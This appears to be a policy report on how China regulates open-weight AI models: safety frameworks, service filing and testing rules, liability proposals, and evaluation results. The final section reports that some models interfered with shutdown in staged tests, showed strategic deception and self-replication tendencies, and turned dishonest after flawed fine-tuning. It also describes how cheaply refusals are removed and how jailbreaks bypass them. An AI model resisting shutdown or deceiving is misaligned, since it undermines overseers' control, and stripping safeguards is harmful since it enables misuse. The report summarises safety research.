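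The 2026 framework keeps the three grading factors, so newly published weights are still hard to grade. This matters more now because, according to CCTV News, the new edition emphasizes grading risks and matching the response to the grade more than before.

### What do the red lines forbid?

The claim about prohibited conduct comes from a question that a state television interviewer asked Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the AI law research institute of the China University of Political Science and Law. 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, reprinted the whole conversation as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The interviewer said that 3.0 calls for a safer open-source ecosystem (开源生态安全) and better management of supply-chain security, especially where people download and use open models. The interviewer added that it specifies prohibited conduct (禁止性行为) and draws red lines (红线), then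 asked how to balance development and safety. Wen answered the question about balance and did not mention a prohibition.

China Daily's English version of the interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), presents excerpts as a continuous statement by Wen, so the interviewer's point about the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain appears as Wen's own. The article also leaves out the red lines.

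TC260's description of open-model risks identifies weaknesses but contains no bans or instructions for addressing them. The interviewer's remark is some evidence that the framework contains a rule on downloading and use, but it does not show what the rule forbids. A ban on removing a model's safeguards would respond directly to the new passage on open models and would affect anyone who fine-tunes one. A ban on downloading models or components from unverified sources would respond to the worry about backdoors and would work mainly as a purchasing rule for companies. The first ban would be much harder to enforce, since people can remove safeguards in private.

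Either rule would apply to people who download or use a model, not to the developer who publishes it, because the interviewer spoke only of downloading and use. This is an important limit on the reported red lines as evidence, since a government that wanted fewer open releases would need a rule for publishers.

Developers have duties under the framework. TC260 wants to define separate safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. The framework has four sets of guidelines, which cover researching and developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. A developer about to publish weights would look to the first set. No set is devoted to publication, even though the drafters have now recognised that a developer cannot repair every copy afterwards.

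### A yardstick for regulators

Framework 3.0 is guidance, so any red line in it carries no penalty of its own. Wen says it can still influence companies by serving as a measuring stick (标尺, which China Daily translates as "benchmark"). Regulators can compare a company's conduct with it during supervision, so a sensible company will meet the standard beforehand. He adds that companies that follow the guidance will earn more trust from customers.

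Regulators can use the framework this way only if they have another reason to examine a company. They have one when the company runs a public AI service, and the framework can then inform what they ask for. They have fewer occasions to apply it to a laboratory that uploads weights and offers no service, and almost none to apply it to an anonymous user who strips out the safeguards. The framework is therefore likely to influence those who deploy models more than those who publish them, unless a binding rule requires a check before release.

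Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped to draft the text, told CCTV News that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. Testing should continue throughout and change as the technology changes. According to the same report, companies should build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. A developer could go through the early steps before publishing a model, and an outside laboratory could verify the results.

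Parts of the guidance may also become formal standards. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV News that industry bodies can collect cases, share incident reports and bring users and security companies together to write standards, some of which could become national ones. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, which could speed up national standards, according to AI Safety in China. A standard for testing open-source components, for example, would address Wang Zhiwei's complaint by setting out a procedure that regulators or customers could require.

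Wen does not expect the framework to hold back innovation. He proposes a "dynamic balance" (动态平衡) between safety and innovation instead of a fixed point, with regulators demanding stronger measures when they find higher risks and relaxing them when risks are lower. He also sees the yearly editions as a way to govern in small, quick steps. This approach is reasonable for hosted services but much less suited to published weights. If regulators discover a serious risk six months after a release, they can require stricter measures only from companies that offer the model as a service and in the developer's next release.

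## What must a Chinese company do before it offers a service built on an open model?

TC260's Frameworks only advise deployers, but a Chinese company's binding duties begin when it offers a generative AI service to the public. The company must usually assess the service's safety, file it with the CAC and label the content it generates. Most of these duties come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other government bodies. The Measures regulate services, so a company that runs a downloaded model for the public has far more duties than the developer who published it.

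### Who counts as a provider?

The Measures cover any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Offering a model through an API counts. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without serving the mainland public are exempt.

The drafters added this exemption after the April 2023 draft. Han Kun Law Offices' comparison of the draft and final texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the draft named research and development alongside use. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, welcomed the change because it greatly reduced the legal burden on developers and reassured companies that wanted AI only for internal work.

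The Measures don't define "the public". Han Kun Law Offices (2023) advised that a company selling only to businesses is not automatically exempt. If a business customer uses the product to answer questions from its own customers, regulators may well treat it as a public service. A trial version with enough testers can also count, as can a product that merely wraps someone else's model.

Providers must file only if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Li and Xu (*一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*) list examples of such services from an earlier CAC regulation, including forums, chat groups, livestreams and the small apps that run inside larger ones. Liu, Duan and colleagues (*AI企业出海（二）*, 2026) read the phrase broadly, to include any service that generates text, images or code for the public. A company planning a public chatbot should therefore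 expect to file.

### Does the exemption cover a developer who only publishes weights?

The exemption probably covers developers who only publish weights, although the Measures don't mention publishing weights. They define generative AI technology as models and related techniques, and a provider as someone who uses that technology to provide a service. On this wording, a developer who uploads weights supplies technology, and the provider is whoever runs the model as a service. This is the more plausible reading because the files generate nothing until someone runs them. A regulator could still argue that the developer is a provider, since the definition includes services offered through interfaces "and other means" and anyone can use a public download. A national AI law could settle the question. In July 2026 China's main planning agency called for faster work on one, according to the law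 firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026).

Two other sets of rules come closer to covering this developer. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, explain that the 2023 rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) require service providers, and some "technical supporters", to file their algorithms. A developer who helps a customer install and adapt a model looks like a technical supporter, but one who only uploads files may not be.

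The trial rules on AI ethics review, in force since March 2026, apply to research itself, in companies as well as universities. Experts must review three kinds of high-risk work a second time: human-machine systems that strongly affect users' emotions or health, models that can steer public attitudes, and highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive settings. Some powerful open models might count as able to steer public attitudes, but publishing weights does not by itself trigger a review.

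The large open-weight developers also run chat apps and APIs, so they have to file those services. Filing permits them to offer the service, but the Measures don't require a developer to wait for a filing number before uploading the weights.

### Filing step by step

Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the procedure:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and obtains a filing form.
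2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents, which include a safety assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office test accounts of two kinds, one with the service's added content filters and one without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If it finds problems, the company corrects the documents or the model and submits them again.
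5. The CAC repeats the review at national level. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

The account without filters is particularly useful when a service is built on an open model, because officials can see roughly how the downloaded weights behave on their own.

Beijing's government has cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

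A company that directly calls a model already on file can use a lighter procedure called registration (登记). A local CAC office handles it, and Guangzhou's guide does not require a safety assessment report. The CAC's notice on newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), applies registration to applications that call a filed model through an API "or other means" (或其他方式). That phrase might cover an unaltered copy running on the company's own servers. It fits a fine-tuned copy poorly, because fine-tuning can change the behaviour that officials tested.

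Companies now register services slightly more often than they file them. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered ones at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026, the CAC counted 1,245 filed and 955 registered, increases of 497 and 520 in ten months.

Besides filing the service itself, a company must file its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service, describing how the system works and what it is for. If it reaches users through a website or app, it also needs an internet content licence, or a simpler filing if the service is non-commercial. Liu and colleagues think a company may need neither the licence nor the simpler filing if it only installs models on business customers' machines or licenses them to other companies.

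### What the company has to test

Companies preparing to file have used TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has covered the same topics since 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as voluntary, but it is meant to support filing and registration, so a company that ignores it risks rejection.

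Both documents use the same list of 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

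A company has to sample each source of training data before collecting it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", the company cannot use that source. It then tests the data as a whole and the model's answers:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
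| Answers to risky questions, checked by hand and again with software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The company compiles the questions itself. It needs at least 2,000 to test the content of answers, with a minimum for each of the 31 risks, and should update them every month. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second group must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive subject.

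The 90% mark applies to the model's original output, before any filter changes it, so a company can't make a failing model pass by adding a keyword blocker. This is a strength of the rule for open models, because the company has to improve the weights themselves.

The marks are less strict than they look. Under TC260-003, a company may assess itself if its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality sign the report. It may also report that it only partly meets the requirements, if it explains the shortfall and how it will correct it. In the national standard, the refusal marks appear only in an appendix "for reference", though the main text still requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubt that officials can enforce the stricter demands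 while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

The data rules best suit a company that trained its own model, because a company that downloaded a model can sample only the data it adds. A companion standard also covers fine-tuning data. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft standard, describes it as treating criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem, along with disinformation and threats to physical safety.

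The national standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which is useful for downloaded models, and to deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning. Providers must also audit their development software, including open-source frameworks, for flaws. An assessor confirms the backdoor check by reviewing the company's methods and records but does not have to search the model independently, so a weak search could pass if it is carefully recorded.

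### Does the base model have to be on file?

In 2024, TC260 required a company building on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. This partly made up for the company not knowing what was in the training data, because officials had already reviewed the original developer's service.

GB/T 45654-2025 drops the requirement. Under its closest provision, providers disclose which foundation model they use, and even this is optional in the assessment. The standard doesn't explain the change or state whether companies should still follow TC260-003.

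In practice, using a filed model remains much easier. Registration is available only to services that call a filed model. The CAC also requires applications already online to display which filed or registered service they use, with the model's name and its filing or registration number. The Measures still require providers to use foundation models from "lawful sources", but don't explain what makes a source lawful. A company can read the newer standard as permission to start from an unfiled model, but it would be wise to ask its provincial CAC office before spending money on fine-tuning.

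Other institutions have started to ask about filing too. On a May 2026 form, Peking University asks staff who fine-tune a model whether the original is Chinese or foreign, whether it is open source, and whether anyone has filed it. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* describes a subsidy that pays up to half the cost of a model service, with a limit of 5 million yuan, even if the customer runs the model privately. To qualify, the model service must be on file with the CAC. Filing therefore matters even for some private uses that the Measures exempt.

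### Labels and duties after launch

Since September 2025, providers have had to put two labels on AI-generated content. One must be visible or audible to users. The other goes in the file's metadata and identifies the provider and the item. App stores must check whether a new app generates content with AI and whether its labels are complete. The model weights don't include the labels, so a deployer has to add them with its own software. Someone who runs a model privately to produce fake photographs can leave them out.

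The Measures treat a provider as the producer of the content its service generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. If a customer uses the service for crime, the provider must act against the account and keep records. Officials may also ask the provider to explain where its training data came from, which is hard for a company that knows only its own fine-tuning data. Penalties come mainly from existing laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can warn a company, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

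The Cybersecurity Law is one of these existing laws. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised some of its fines and added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. The article gives regulators a firmer legal basis for later rules, but it doesn't add a step companies must complete before launch.

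In the first stage of a 2026 enforcement campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree.

Since July 2026, companies that offer services for continuing emotional companionship have had further duties. They must submit a safety assessment when they launch such a service and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. Xie and colleagues note that these rules do not cover ordinary customer service and work assistants.

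### One company, three projects

Suppose a travel agency in Guangzhou downloads a Chinese open model and fine-tunes it on past customer conversations. It wants to offer the fine-tuned model on its website as a chatbot that anyone can use.

The agency first looks up the base model in the CAC's public list. A match helps but isn't conclusive, because the filed service may run a different version from the one the agency downloaded. Next, the agency checks the customer conversations, obtains consent for any personal information and removes unsuitable material. It then tests the fine-tuned model with the filters off, looks for backdoors and prepares the documents. Because it has altered the model, it should plan for full filing. If it had connected its website to the developer's own filed service, it could probably have registered with the local office and skipped the safety assessment report.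 Either way, it displays its filing or registration number, labels the chatbot's output and handles complaints.

The agency then tries the same project with an American open model. Under TC260-003, the project would automatically fail unless someone had filed the base model in China. The newer standard drops that requirement, and neither it nor the Measures bans foreign base models. But the agency cannot use registration if the model is not on file, so it would have to persuade provincial and national reviewers to accept a model whose developer they have never examined. The model would probably also need more fine-tuning, since a model trained abroad may answer questions about Chinese politics in ways that fail the content test.

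Finally, the agency might let only its own staff use either model, to draft itineraries. The Measures do not apply to this internal use, so the agency does not have to file the model or run the tests, even if the model is foreign. Laws on personal information and data security still apply. The exemption ends if the agency lets customers use the model directly. Even when the Measures do not apply, a backdoor could leak the agency's records as easily from an internal tool as from a public one.

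| Project | Do the Measures apply? | Likely procedure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot that calls a filed Chinese service | Yes | Registration | Depends on the developer's service |
| Public chatbot on a fine-tuned Chinese model | Yes | Full filing | Original training data is unavailable |
| Public chatbot on a fine-tuned foreign model | Yes | Full filing | Reviewers may not accept an unfiled base model |
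| Staff tool on either model | No | None under the Measures | Nobody has to check for backdoors |

### Which harms do the tests catch?

The tests mainly check for forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. A company could treat weapons instructions as promotion of terrorism, or as "other content" that the law prohibits, but it does not have to write questions about them.

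Even if a company includes questions about weapons, they have little effect on whether its model passes. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 questions are requests for help with weapons. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that answered all ten in full would lose one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. The separate refusal test is stricter, but a company can also fill it with questions on other subjects.

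In 2024 TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. Five months after that standard was issued, TC260 covered several of the same dangers at greater length in Framework 2.0. China's official guidance on frontier risk has therefore developed faster than the tests companies use for filing.

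The tests also measure a model's answers, not its abilities. A model may refuse to write malware and still be able to write it. The rules don't require anyone to fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and retest it, or to measure how well it can break into a network. This matters less for a hosted chatbot, because the provider must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal requests. Neither control applies to people who run the weights themselves.

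The national standard does cover one kind of model that runs on a user's own device, the kind a company builds into a phone. Users must activate the model through an official channel, the phone must filter output and keep safety logs, and the company must send fixes when it finds security flaws. The CAC reported three newly filed phone services for September and October 2026. These rules work because the company keeps a connection to the software on each phone, which a developer who publishes weights does not have.

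## Who do Chinese legal scholars think should answer for harm done with an open model?

The Interim Measures hold service providers responsible for the content they generate, but don't divide liability among everyone involved in an open model. China has no general AI law that does so either. The legal scholars who have proposed one mostly want to exempt developers who give their models away from liability, and to hold liable whoever adapts the model, offers it as a service or uses it. They differ on whether this exemption should have conditions and whether it should cover the most capable models.

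Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights for free. An unidentifiable person abroad fine-tunes a copy to impersonate bank staff. A small company sells access to the altered model as an online chat service, and one of its customers uses it to defraud a pensioner in Chengdu of her savings. The developer is the easiest of the four to find and probably the richest, but it was the least involved in the fraud.

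Developers can be sued over an open model even if they did not have to file it. Zhu Yue of Tongji University led a paper in *Science* on China's AI rules, which concluded that publishing a model on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face requires no filing, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025). That supports the view that the Measures exempt developers who only upload weights. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the paper had co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both companies benefit from the exemption. Zhu's team defends openness partly on safety grounds, arguing that countries need to cooperate closely to build institutions that can prevent reckless use of frontier AI, and that this cooperation depends on openness.

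### The argument for exempting developers

Han Xuzhi, of the East China University of Political Science and Law, makes the fullest case for exemption in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of short essays. He wants an AI law to cover every stage from development to use, but to exclude people who provide AI free and open source. His main reason is that they cannot effectively control what others do with their models. He also thinks extra duties would damage the open-source community on which the industry depends. In the same collection, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, recommends exempting open-source models from legal liability.

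Han and Cheng also helped to write the best-known academic proposal, the Scholars' Draft of March 2024. In it, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, propose two separate protections:

- **Article 90** makes the provider of a foundation model jointly liable if it knew, or should have known, that someone was using the model illegally and did not take the necessary measures. The victim could then claim the full loss from either party. This rule does not apply if the model is open source.
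- **Article 95** excludes free and open-source AI from the law altogether.

A developer that publishes its weights but charges large companies for using them would get only the first protection.

An open-source developer cannot control copies of its model that others have downloaded. This is a strong argument against a rule like the one in Article 90, which would punish the developer for failing to stop misuse of those copies. The developer's potential liability would also be unlimited, because any download could lead to a claim and the developer earns nothing from most downloads.

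However, the argument only covers what happens after publication. Before that, the developer chooses the training data, decides how thoroughly to test the model and can keep the weights private. Han gives good reasons not to make developers police copies, but they don't excuse carelessness before release.

The American legal scholar Bryan Choi objects on different grounds. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* traces the special treatment of open source to an old and discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Ordinary liability law, he argues, does not excuse people who cause harm because they were being generous. This casts doubt on the requirement that the model be free of charge, though it does not answer Han's point about control. If lack of control justifies the exemption, it should also cover developers that charge for their weights, since they have no more control over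 the copies than developers that give them away.

Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offers a more cautious version in his essay on a rival proposal, the Model AI Law 2.0. People who provide AI free and open source could have their liability reduced or waived "under certain conditions" (在一定条件下). Zhou does not list the conditions, but legislators could require developers to test a model before publishing it, which would address careless release. His proposal also includes a "negative list" of activities that need a permit. The list can cover research and development as well as services, so it could in principle stop a dangerous model before anyone publishes it.

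### Which developers would qualify?

The Scholars' Draft's exemption for "free and open-source AI" needs a definition of open source, but the draft's article on terms does not include one. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, acknowledges that the term's meaning is disputed.

The legal article *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026) distinguishes traditional open-source software, which is code with fixed logic, from model weights, which produce outputs by probability. It concludes that the term "open source" no longer fits Chinese open-weight releases, because their legal character and licence terms depart from the spirit of open source.

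Legislators would have trouble with either definition. If they required information about training data, as the standard definition does, few if any of the leading Chinese models would qualify. If they accepted any model with downloadable weights, a company could escape liability while keeping its training data secret.

The large developers are also hard to call non-commercial, since they sell API access and, according to the same article, publish weights partly to speed up the adaptation of Chinese chips. Han's wording helps with this problem because he would exclude the *act* of providing AI free and open source, not the company that does it. A company could then be exempt from liability for the free download but fully liable for its paid service.

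### Duties that grow with capability

Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who led the Scholars' Draft, combines the exemption with stricter rules for what she calls "critical AI" (关键人工智能). The category covers AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach a certain level of capability. Developers and providers of these systems would have to assess and disclose risks, prepare for emergencies and assign people to these tasks. Zhang argues that concentrating duties on a few systems lightens the burden on everyone else.

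The best reason for her approach is that a blanket exemption treats a translation model and a model that can break into computer networks alike, although a mistake with the second could do far more harm. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on the planned legislation, similarly argues that rules should reflect what AI systems can do and where they are used, rather than treat all AI alike. Wen Yuheng's "dynamic balance" between safety and innovation is consistent with this view. Wen adds that unsafe innovation may do so much damage that society gains little from it, but he does not discuss who should be liable in that interview.

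The threshold in Zhang's plan is based on capability, so it could apply to a model before anyone has deployed it. It is less clear that it would apply to a free open model. Under Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft, the law does not cover free and open-source AI at all, so the extra duties would disappear however powerful the model was. So would two other safeguards:

- Providers of critical AI must pay for harm unless they can prove that they were not at fault. For ordinary AI, they pay if they have failed to meet their obligations under the law.
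- Developers of general-purpose AI must assess its safety regularly and report the results to the authorities.

Zhang's own essay allows for a narrower exemption. She writes that whoever builds on a foundation model, including an open one, should bear legal liability, but that the foundation model's provider should keep an "appropriate duty of care" (适当的注意义务). She does not explain what this duty involves or say explicitly that it applies to open-source providers. Ending the exemption at the capability threshold would be the most sensible way to reconcile her two aims. This would not affect most open-source developers, and the few laboratories it did affect would be the ones best able to pay for testing.

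Capability thresholds also have weaknesses. Zhang does not propose a figure, and a model that a developer measures just below the threshold may exceed it after someone else fine-tunes it. Cheng would have regulators consider the number of users and the setting as well as technical ability, but, as with TC260's grading scheme, users and setting are hard to know before the weights are released. Capability is also a poor guide to the risk of crimes that even a weak model can help commit.

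### Making the deployer answer

Yao Xu, a governance scholar at Fudan University, says that no country makes foundation-model developers bear unlimited joint liability, and that most liability falls on products and applications (Yao 2026, *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, an interview). Anyone can download an open model, so later problems are hard to trace to its developer. Yao knows that many people want safety valves built into open models, but he considers this difficult both technically and as policy.

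This approach also makes sense because the deployer decides what the model is for, deals with the users, earns money from them, and can shut the service down.

In February 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform where users could generate images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, using small add-ons that adapt an image model. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, the court found that the platform owed a duty of care because it served end users directly, had modified an open-source model for specific uses, and profited from the images. The ruling concerns copyright, and a court might weigh fraud differently. But none of these reasons is specific to copyright, and none would apply to a developer who only uploads weights.

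Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) place more responsibility on users. In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, they argue that whether a generative model does harm depends mainly on the person who writes the instructions, adjusts the settings and chooses when to use it. They would ask ordinary users to label AI-generated content and check the results. Professionals whose use carries high risks would also have to manage those risks, control the quality of the data they put in, and update and maintain the system. The duty to maintain the system is especially useful for open models because their developers cannot repair them after release.

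Cheng replies that service providers often have little control themselves, and that lawmakers already tend to impose too much liability on them. She therefore wants a safe harbour to protect providers that act promptly once someone reports a violation. The Scholars' Draft includes one, but a provider would still be liable if it knew or should have known about the violation and did nothing. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (April 2025) reported that an updated academic proposal would strengthen this protection.

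Each of Cheng's two recommendations is reasonable, but together they could leave a victim with nobody to sue. Suppose a hidden flaw in an open model makes a company's chatbot send a customer's savings to the wrong person. The developer is exempt and the company did not know about the flaw, so the customer, who did nothing wrong, bears the loss by default. A limited duty on developers to look for serious flaws before publication would narrow this gap without making them responsible for every later use.

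### The stranger who fine-tuned the model

If legislators adopted the full exemption, the pensioner in Chengdu could not use the AI law to claim from the developer. The Scholars' Draft applies to conduct abroad that harms people in China, so she could in theory claim from the stranger, but she doesn't know who that is, and a foreign court or police force might not help even if she did.

The wording of Article 95 would also exempt the stranger from the AI law if they published the altered weights free of charge, because the fraud model would itself be free and open-source AI. Zhang and colleagues are very unlikely to have intended this. Legislators could prevent it by denying the exemption to anyone who knowingly adapts a model for crime. Even with the exemption, other laws would still apply, so the police could investigate the stranger for fraud.

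Duties based on capability would do little more for her. Impersonating a bank clerk takes only fluent, persuasive conversation, which many models below any likely threshold can manage. If the developer's model were above the threshold and the exemption did not apply, the developer would have to show that it was not at fault. It could probably do so if it had tested the model properly, because the skills useful for fraud are the same ones useful for customer service. Zhang's approach suits rarer abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software, which a developer can test for and might decide not to release.

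The pensioner's best chance is to claim from the company that ran the chat service. It dealt with the fraudster directly and took his money, which are two of the three reasons the Hangzhou court gave. If it advertised a model that could pass for bank staff, it could hardly say it suspected nothing. But if the fraudster has a suitable computer and runs the stranger's model at home, there is no deployer, and the pensioner can claim only from the fraudster.

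Criminal law draws similar distinctions. China has a separate offence of assisting online crime, which courts apply increasingly often. Yu and Chen (2025), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服*, propose judging helpers by how closely their help is connected to the crime. Courts would ask whether the help was necessary, how close the causal link was and how much the help contributed to the crime as a whole. The helper would also have to be aware of the connection. Yu and Chen discuss online crime in general, but their test can plausibly be applied here. The stranger built a tool for fraud, so the connection is strong. The company's guilt would depend largely on what it knew. The developer published a general-purpose tool and knew nothing of this fraud, so its connection is weak.

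Only strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even when they have been careful, would reliably give the pensioner a defendant who could afford to pay. It would also make developers liable for harm done by any criminal who downloads their models, and none of these scholars proposes it.

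## What have safety tests found in Chinese open-weight models?

Tests of Chinese open-weight models have found growing hacking ability, strong knowledge of biology, and refusals that attackers can usually get around. In staged tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. The Chinese models' most dangerous abilities still trail those of the best American closed models, usually by several months. Most results come from hosted copies that nobody had retrained for harm, so they may understate what a determined person could do with a downloaded model.

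### Why a hosted model's score can understate the risk

Evaluators run capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and safety tests, which measure what it is willing to do. They might test capability by giving the model a practice server to break into, and safety by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. The results are hard to separate on a hosted service, because when a model refuses a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done it.

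Suppose a hosted model refuses 70 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 15 of the other 30. A tester who counts refusals as failures would score it at 15%. If the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, the model would score about 50% after someone removed its refusals.

Removing safety training is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed it from a large Llama 2 model, made by the American company Meta, for less than $200 in computing costs.

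Testers can better estimate the risk of open weights by switching off the guardrails or using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model out of its refusals. The most thorough method is to fine-tune the model for harm and then test it. OpenAI's researchers did this to the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025). They gave one version access to a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained another on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The retrained models still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" level for biological risk.

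A score from testing a hosted model can also overstate what an ordinary person gets by downloading it. The provider may run the full-size model with search and other tools, while someone at home may only be able to run a compressed copy. This matters less for well-resourced attackers, who can rent machines that run the full-size model.

### What the Chinese monitoring programmes found

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a series of technical reports that sort models into green, yellow and red zones, using voluntary guidance it wrote with Concordia AI. The first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and deception. No model reached the red zone. Every model stayed in the green zone for hacking and for carrying out AI research without control, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for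 self-replication and strategic deception.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Seven were open-weight, and six of those were Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The researchers ran models as agents in an isolated environment and set them capture-the-flag challenges. Models with better general reasoning attacked more successfully. They solved easy and medium challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake by trying something else.

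In one of the team's experiments, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when 1% to 5% of their fine-tuning data was flawed. A company adapting an open model could cause this by accident, and the original developer would never know. China's filing rules might not catch it either, since the manual check of training data allows up to 4% of items to be unacceptable and mainly covers illegal content.

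Concordia AI monitors more developers and repeats its tests over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers worldwide. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary, the highest risk index rose over one year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe, so their net risk was greater.

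Among Chinese model families, the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell for hacking, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biology. Across the field, open-weight models were about as capable and as safe as proprietary ones, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. That finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because open-weight models' safeguards are much easier to remove than those of proprietary models.

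The 2026 updates were more worrying. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so the August indices may not be directly comparable with those of 2025.

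### How well can the models hack?

The limits that Liu and colleagues found did not last long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, got about as far on this network as a closed model that the American company Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. On 70 shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it.

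Moonshot's Kimi K3 got further in the simulated attack the following month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot had launched the hosted model a week earlier and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

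The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks can be harder targets than the simulation, which has no defenders, does not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers built in.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Models earn partial credit as they progress from triggering a flaw to taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

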